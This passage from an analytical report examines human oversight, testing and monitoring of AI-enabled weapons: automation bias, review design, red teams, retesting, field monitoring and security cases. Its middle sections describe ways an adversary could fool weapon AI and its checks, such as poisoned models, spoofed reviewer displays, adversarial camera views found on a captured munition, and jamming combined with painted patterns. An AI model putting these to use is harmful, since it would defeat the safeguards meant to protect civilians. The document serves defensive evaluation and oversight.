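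Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. People who know a little about AI may be more likely to follow its advice than people who know nothing about it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

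However, changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to accept help.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets took the same test in May 2025.

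| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for security. The second row's percentages are lower because they also count rounds when the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. A rate of 8.3% means the cadets would have followed about one in 12 pieces of wrong advice.

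The last row probably doesn't measure algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

The cadets' training may explain why wrong advice misled them less, but the study cannot prove it. They were already better at the task, although wrong advice still misled them less after the researchers adjusted for that. They also took the test three years after the public did. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus and were not officers deciding whether to kill. The test also did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert.

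Cadets switched nearly twice as often when an adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible in ordinary use, but an enemy who compromises the system can exploit that trust.

Other work suggests that people overtrust AI advice even when deciding whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulated experiments in which random advice from a robot made participants about 20% less accurate. Participants were more reluctant to change their minds about people they had identified as civilian allies than about those they had identified as enemies, so bad advice may be more likely to make people spare an enemy than kill a civilian.

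A compromised system may also affect reviewers after it is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports non-military experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI continued to make its errors when they worked without it. An owner who discovers a poisoned model should therefore replace it and retrain the people who used it.

### The Vincennes

People can also make mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

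The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data.

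Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and code, but people had to put them together. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a changing number on a small display. Kahn and colleagues give the system too much credit when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong label, while the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Training crews simply to trust the machine more or to trust it less would make one of these mistakes more likely. Both disasters happened in the air, which Ramos considers an easier setting for machines than a street.

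### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs a source of evidence that the platform cannot alter, such as live video from a drone that does not send data to the platform. If two reviewers both examine all 1,000 nominations and each independently catches half of the 100 errors, 25 errors remain. If both look at the same forged evidence, all 100 may remain. At 80 nominations an hour, double review also cuts the time for each review to 45 seconds, so one reviewer with a separate source may be a better safeguard than two who share a screen. Reviewers should also record their own judgment before they see the platform's label, as participants in the experiments did.

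The screen should show how uncertain a nomination is and why, so that reviewers can spend more time on doubtful cases. In an hour, two reviewers can together check 60 clear cases for one minute each and 20 doubtful ones for three minutes each. An attacker who can raise a confidence score can move a false nomination into the quick group, so the platform should send a random sample of clear cases for the longer check. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, while prompts to verify the output independently work better.

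Displays need protection because an intruder could show the reviewer a barracks while sending the weapon the coordinates of a school. The approval should carry a cryptographic tag, like the ones on radio orders, that covers the exact coordinates and evidence. A separate device should show the reviewer what he is approving and calculate the tag.

Reviewers also need enough time to refuse. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and a nomination nobody has examined should expire. How much time real reviewers get is often disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds for each target from Lavender were probably wrong, and that the error levels Israeli commanders accepted mattered more.

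Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. A review of earlier studies, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A force can counter this by mixing known false nominations into the queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching a weapon. If reviewers reject 50 out of 100 false nominations, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, and the force can use a measured value for *c* instead of an assumed one.

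### The April 2026 doctrine

The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, a weaker form of control than requiring human approval. Depending on what the monitors can stop, this could replace approval with a veto.

According to NDTV, the passage comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a forecast, not an order to field such systems. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but that statement does not specify which decisions are critical.

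The case for the change is that people may be too slow. Fifty drones flying at 40 metres a second cover the last 2 kilometres to a base in 50 seconds. One person approving every shot would have one second per drone. According to the doctrine, AI should also be able to check a target against data from several platforms faster than people can. If those sources are independent, the faster check could also be better.

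UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Anthropic doubts that its model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons and wants people to make the final decision to use force. Accountability is a further problem, because a supervisor with one second to veto a strike can be blamed for it without having had a real chance to prevent it.

The argument that human approval takes too long is convincing for incoming drones but weak for most other targets. A building will not move during a five-minute check, and even a mobile radar will usually stay put that long. The queue causes more delay than the check itself. At five minutes each, two reviewers can check 24 nominations an hour, so keeping up with 80 an hour would take seven reviewers. The five additional salaries would cost little compared with the missiles used on the targets they review.

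Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested in June that the update to Directive 3000.09 might relax the human-judgment standard for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. A better dividing line would be how quickly the target can do harm. For example, a base's guns could have advance permission to fire for two minutes on drones inside a marked zone, while an attack on a building would still need a person's approval.

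## Testing and monitoring against an enemy who adapts

A base commander who lets guns fire for two minutes without approval is relying on tests run months earlier. The Department of Defense wants those tests to show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Ordinary testing measures how often a weapon fails by chance. An adaptive enemy is harder to test for because he looks for conditions the testers left out.

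### What a clean record proves

Suppose a munition attacks the wrong target in a share *p* of its flights, and each flight is independent of the others. The chance of *n* flights without a wrong attack is:

*chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ*

To find the highest plausible failure rate, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 1,000 clean flights, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

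At 20 flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than four years. They would also require 30 times the force's stock of 1,000 radar-hunting munitions, unless the test versions can land and fly again.

The flights must also be independent and resemble real missions. If testers fly 1,000 times over each of 30 sites, and the munition either always or never fails at a given site, they have 30 independent results instead of 30,000. Seeing no failures then shows only that the munition fails at fewer than about one site in ten.

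An enemy deliberately makes real missions differ from the tests. Suppose one camera view in a million makes the munition's model mistake a bus for a radar. Testers who try 30,000 random views have a 97% chance of seeing no mistake, and if they see none, they can correctly conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. But someone with a captured munition can show its model 1,000 views a second. Even choosing them at random, he will find a bad one in about 17 minutes on average. If he can recreate that view on a road, he can cause the mistake whenever he wants.

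### Teams that search for the bad case

Testers can also search for the bad case. American cyber tests of weapons typically have two stages. In the first, testers work openly with the programme's engineers to list the system's weaknesses. In the second, a red team attacks the system as an enemy would, while a military unit operates and defends it. The second stage also tests whether the unit notices the intrusion. One test early in development is not enough, because the directive requires repeated cyber testing.

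The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that Pentagon tests had routinely found mission-critical cyber weaknesses in weapons under development, according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018). In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

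That report is eight years old and cannot show how secure today's weapons are. GAO's interviews covered only nine programme offices, a sample that HS Today describes as non-generalizable. But its finding that programme officials dismissed some test results as unrealistic is still relevant, because their successors could use the directive's phrase "realistic and practicable" to do the same. Someone outside the programme should therefore decide which attacks are realistic.

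DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched a programme called SABER in 2025 to build a red team for battlefield AI. It wants the team to combine adversarial examples with physical, cyber and electronic attacks on air and ground vehicles that forces could soon use. Combining them is sensible because one attack can make another possible. For example, jamming satellite navigation might force a munition to navigate by camera, and a painted pattern might then fool the camera. Testing the satellite receiver and the camera separately would miss this.

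Red-team results are most useful when they include how many people took part, how long they had and what they had access to. A commander can do more with a finding that two people compromised the system in one day without inside help than with a finding that the system is vulnerable.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. If ten independent teams of similar skill all fail, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of such teams would succeed. If the true figure is 10%, there is a 35% chance that all ten of the owner's teams fail, and an 88% chance that at least one of 20 such enemy teams succeeds. The enemy may also have better people or more time. No formula accounts for these advantages, so a clean red-team report should expire after a set period.

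### What simulation adds

A computer can run 30,000 simulated missions overnight, but the results only measure how a weapon performs in the simulator. Suppose a munition makes no wrong attacks in a million simulated flights, which puts its simulated failure rate below 3 in a million, but the simulator leaves out glare from wet roads. If one real mission in 1,000 involves such glare, and the munition fails half the time in it, the real failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, and another million flights in the same simulator would not reveal this.

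Simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that there are none. A program can vary the light, the angle and the enemy's decoys until the munition makes a mistake, and testers can then recreate the worst cases on a range. They should also run a sample of ordinary scenes both in simulation and on the range and compare the results. These can differ greatly, as they did for the printed patterns that worked far better on a screen than on a parked car.

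### Retesting after an update

The directive's rules on retesting depend partly on operating states. An operating state describes what the weapon is doing, and a "state transition matrix" sets out which states can follow which. The radar-hunting munition might have five states: travelling, searching, attacking, circling and disarmed. There are 20 possible transitions between them, and the designers might allow eight. If an update adds a sixth state for leaving a jammed area, the number of possible transitions rises to 30.

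Under the directive, testers must look for new states after an update, and the Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests of each one. A change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole weapon. The second rule matters because a state can be harmless by itself but dangerous in sequence, and tests of that state alone would not reveal the danger. Suppose the munition checks its search box only when it moves from searching to attacking. If the update also lets it move straight from leaving a jammed area to attacking, an enemy can use a jammer to make it strike outside the box.

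Retraining a camera model may change which objects the munition attacks without changing the states or the moves. Testers then have to rely on a broader rule, that no change may degrade critical safety features. They could run the old and new models on the same 30,000 stored scenes and examine every scene where the two disagree. If there are 40, a small team can finish in a day. The red team also has to start its search again, because patterns designed to fool the old model are a poor test of the new one.

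### Watching for change in the field

The senior review before fielding also checks that someone will monitor the weapon in use. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes a 2022 GAO warning that fielded AI needs continuous monitoring in case new data make it perform worse.

Suppose the force fires 50 munitions a day, and each sends a short report before it dives. If the camera and radio receiver normally disagree about the target in 2% of flights, there will be one disagreement a day on average. Six or more would occur by chance on the same day less than once in five years, so six in a day is a good reason to investigate.

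A cautious enemy might only double the rate, to two a day. A daily limit of six would then take about 70 days on average to raise an alarm. A monthly total would show the change much sooner, with about 60 disagreements instead of 30. Monitoring therefore needs both a short and a long window, because a daily limit can miss a small, lasting change just as a navigation filter misses a slow drift.

Jamming can also block the reports, and the munitions that encounter an enemy's new method may be the ones that fail to report. If reports normally arrive from 45 of 50 flights and suddenly arrive from only 20, the owner should treat the missing reports as a warning too.

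### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

For its study of 14 October 2026, GAO asked officials in ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment.

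Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, KJZZ reports. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's responsible-AI tenets, although four had requirements that did not match them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

GAO also examined the organisation behind the tenets. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four parts of the department had problems that the council could have helped with. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the responsible-AI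 division's seven empty posts during a restructuring.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the division's staffing needs. A GAO representative confirmed to KJZZ that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74% (95% confidence interval).

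The answers are also hard to interpret. A team that has identified risks may be more careful than one that has found none, and an official who doesn't know about monitoring may not be the person in charge of it. The answers don't show whether any of the ten systems works, or whether following the tenets makes a system harder to deceive. The survey is small, but it is enough to show that a problem exists. For at least three projects, the official who answered GAO's questionnaire didn't know who, if anyone, would monitor the system in use.

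### A smaller test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the main independent check on these tests and approves the test plans of major programmes.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. These figures come from a GAO report of 30 June 2026. Legis1, which also summarises the report, says the office's 2025 oversight list had 173 programmes, or almost six for each remaining civilian post, compared with 1.4 before the cut.

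The Pentagon also has a faster route for buying weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition, which should deliver within five years. As of February 2026, the test office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on this route. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

People whose office has shrunk are not neutral, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office as still ensuring adequate testing and independent evaluations. But nobody disputes that the directive's testing rules apply to every weapon, whichever route it takes, while the test office judges the results only for weapons under its oversight. For the other 95 or so efforts, the service that wants the weapon will largely decide whether it has passed.

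### The cost of waiting

In his counter-drone memo of September 2026, Hegseth argues the opposite, that slow approval is itself a danger. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. A working defence could have saved them, though the attack does not prove that a slow review left the base exposed.

The same review can be worthwhile for one weapon and too slow for another, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new gun would save two lives a month and a full review takes six months, so the delay would lead to 12 deaths. Suppose also that a hidden flaw would kill 60 people and the review has a two-in-three chance of finding it. If the flaw exists, the review saves 40 lives on average, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 30%. For a weapon that would save one life every ten months, with the other numbers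 unchanged, the threshold is 1.5%.

Several of the memo's measures suit a defence that a base needs immediately. An interim approval lets the base in most danger use the gun while the paperwork continues, and the approval can lapse if later tests go badly. According to ExecutiveGov, a delivery also counts as a success under the memo only once trained people can use the system lawfully and safely.

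Its rules on reuse need more care. If another service has already cleared a component, configuration or test result, approvers must use that documentation for commanders who face the same threat. Repeating an identical test wastes time, but a result from a desert base may not apply beside an airport, where the radar detects hundreds of friendly aircraft a day. The approver should have to identify how the two sites differ and test those differences.

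The memo's incentives also favour approval. It requires a signed explanation for each refusal, and Vincent reports that the corrected copy of 5 November also tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Neither account describes a similar record for approvals that go wrong. An official who approves a weapon should have to sign a record of the risks of approving it.

Skipping tests would probably do little to speed up the largest programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had started on the faster route with technology that needed more time to develop. The average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). A six-month review is about 4% of that time, but half the time needed for a cheap drone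 that takes a year to develop, so the complaint about delay is stronger for such drones. Faster testing is the better remedy, and the Pentagon considers it crucial to quicker delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) concluded that the department needed to update its policies to support it.

### Combat as the test

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would rely heavily on results from the field. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run Project Agincourt, the effort to create the command, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. They promised not to declare systems "ready on paper". MeriTalk notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

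There is a good argument for testing weapons in combat, because it is the only test against a real enemy. Ukrainian gunners learned more about jamming from a few months of firing Excalibur shells than from any American test range. A force can also use what it learns in combat to update its drones every month.

Combat is still a poor way to find rare but terrible failures. By the same calculation as before, twenty successful missions show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Commanders may never learn that a munition hit the wrong truck 80 kilometres behind enemy lines. A capable enemy may also save his best attack for a major war, because using it in a small one would give the weapon's owner time to fix the flaw it exploits. A clean combat record against militias is therefore weak evidence that a weapon would work reliably against China.

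Competitions that reward only hits and low cost have a similar weakness. Organisers could pay a red team for every entry it defeats, so that companies have a reason to invest in resisting deception.

The command may also judge weapons that it buys itself. According to Vincent, its planners intend to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December, and they say that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Greater buying power would increase the command's need for testers who do not work for it.

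### A security case before fielding

Engineers in Britain's offshore oil industry have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. A security case for a weapon would argue that it is secure enough against deliberate attacks. It would list the places and targets the weapon is meant for, the kinds of attacker it should withstand, and how much access each one has. For each claim, it would give the evidence and the event that would make the claim doubtful. The table does this for the radar-hunting munition.

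| Claim | Evidence before fielding | Event that should suspend use |
|---|---|---|
| It stays inside its box despite spoofing | Flights against a real spoofer, including slow drifts | One comes down or strikes outside the box |
| It tells radars from decoys and civilian vehicles | Stored scenes, and a red team with a copy of the model | A wrong attack, or a new decoy that works |
| Only its owner can give it orders or updates | Cyber tests of the munition, headquarters and the build system | Somebody steals a key or breaks into the build system |
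| One captured munition does not expose the rest | Laboratory attempts to extract its keys and model | The enemy recovers an intact one |
| The owner will notice if its behaviour changes | A drill with planted faults | Reports stop arriving |

The case should also state what the tests did not cover, such as fog or an insider at the factory, and name the official who accepts that risk. Its conclusions should expire after a fixed time, perhaps six months in a war, because the enemy keeps learning even if the weapon stays the same.

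A security case can become a mere formality. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. The owner of an autonomous weapon should therefore pay an independent team to try to disprove the security case, and give that team the same access as the attackers described in it.

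Suspension needs limits too, because an enemy can exploit it. If one wrong attack grounds every munition, the enemy may stage one on the morning of an offensive. The scope of a suspension should match the suspected cause. If a new decoy appears in one valley, a military might suspend use near that valley's villages but continue flights over open sea. If a signing key is stolen, the military should suspend every munition that has accepted an update since the theft, wherever it is. If nobody can explain a wrong attack, the military should ground every munition running that software version, since all of them may share the flaw, but not those running a version written independently.

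Someone other than the commander who wants a suspended weapon back should decide when its use can resume. That person needs to know what caused the event that led to the suspension, or at least which conditions to avoid, and needs a red-team result for the repaired version. In an emergency, a commander could still ask to use the suspended weapon against a single target if they gave a signed reason and someone able to stop the weapon was watching.
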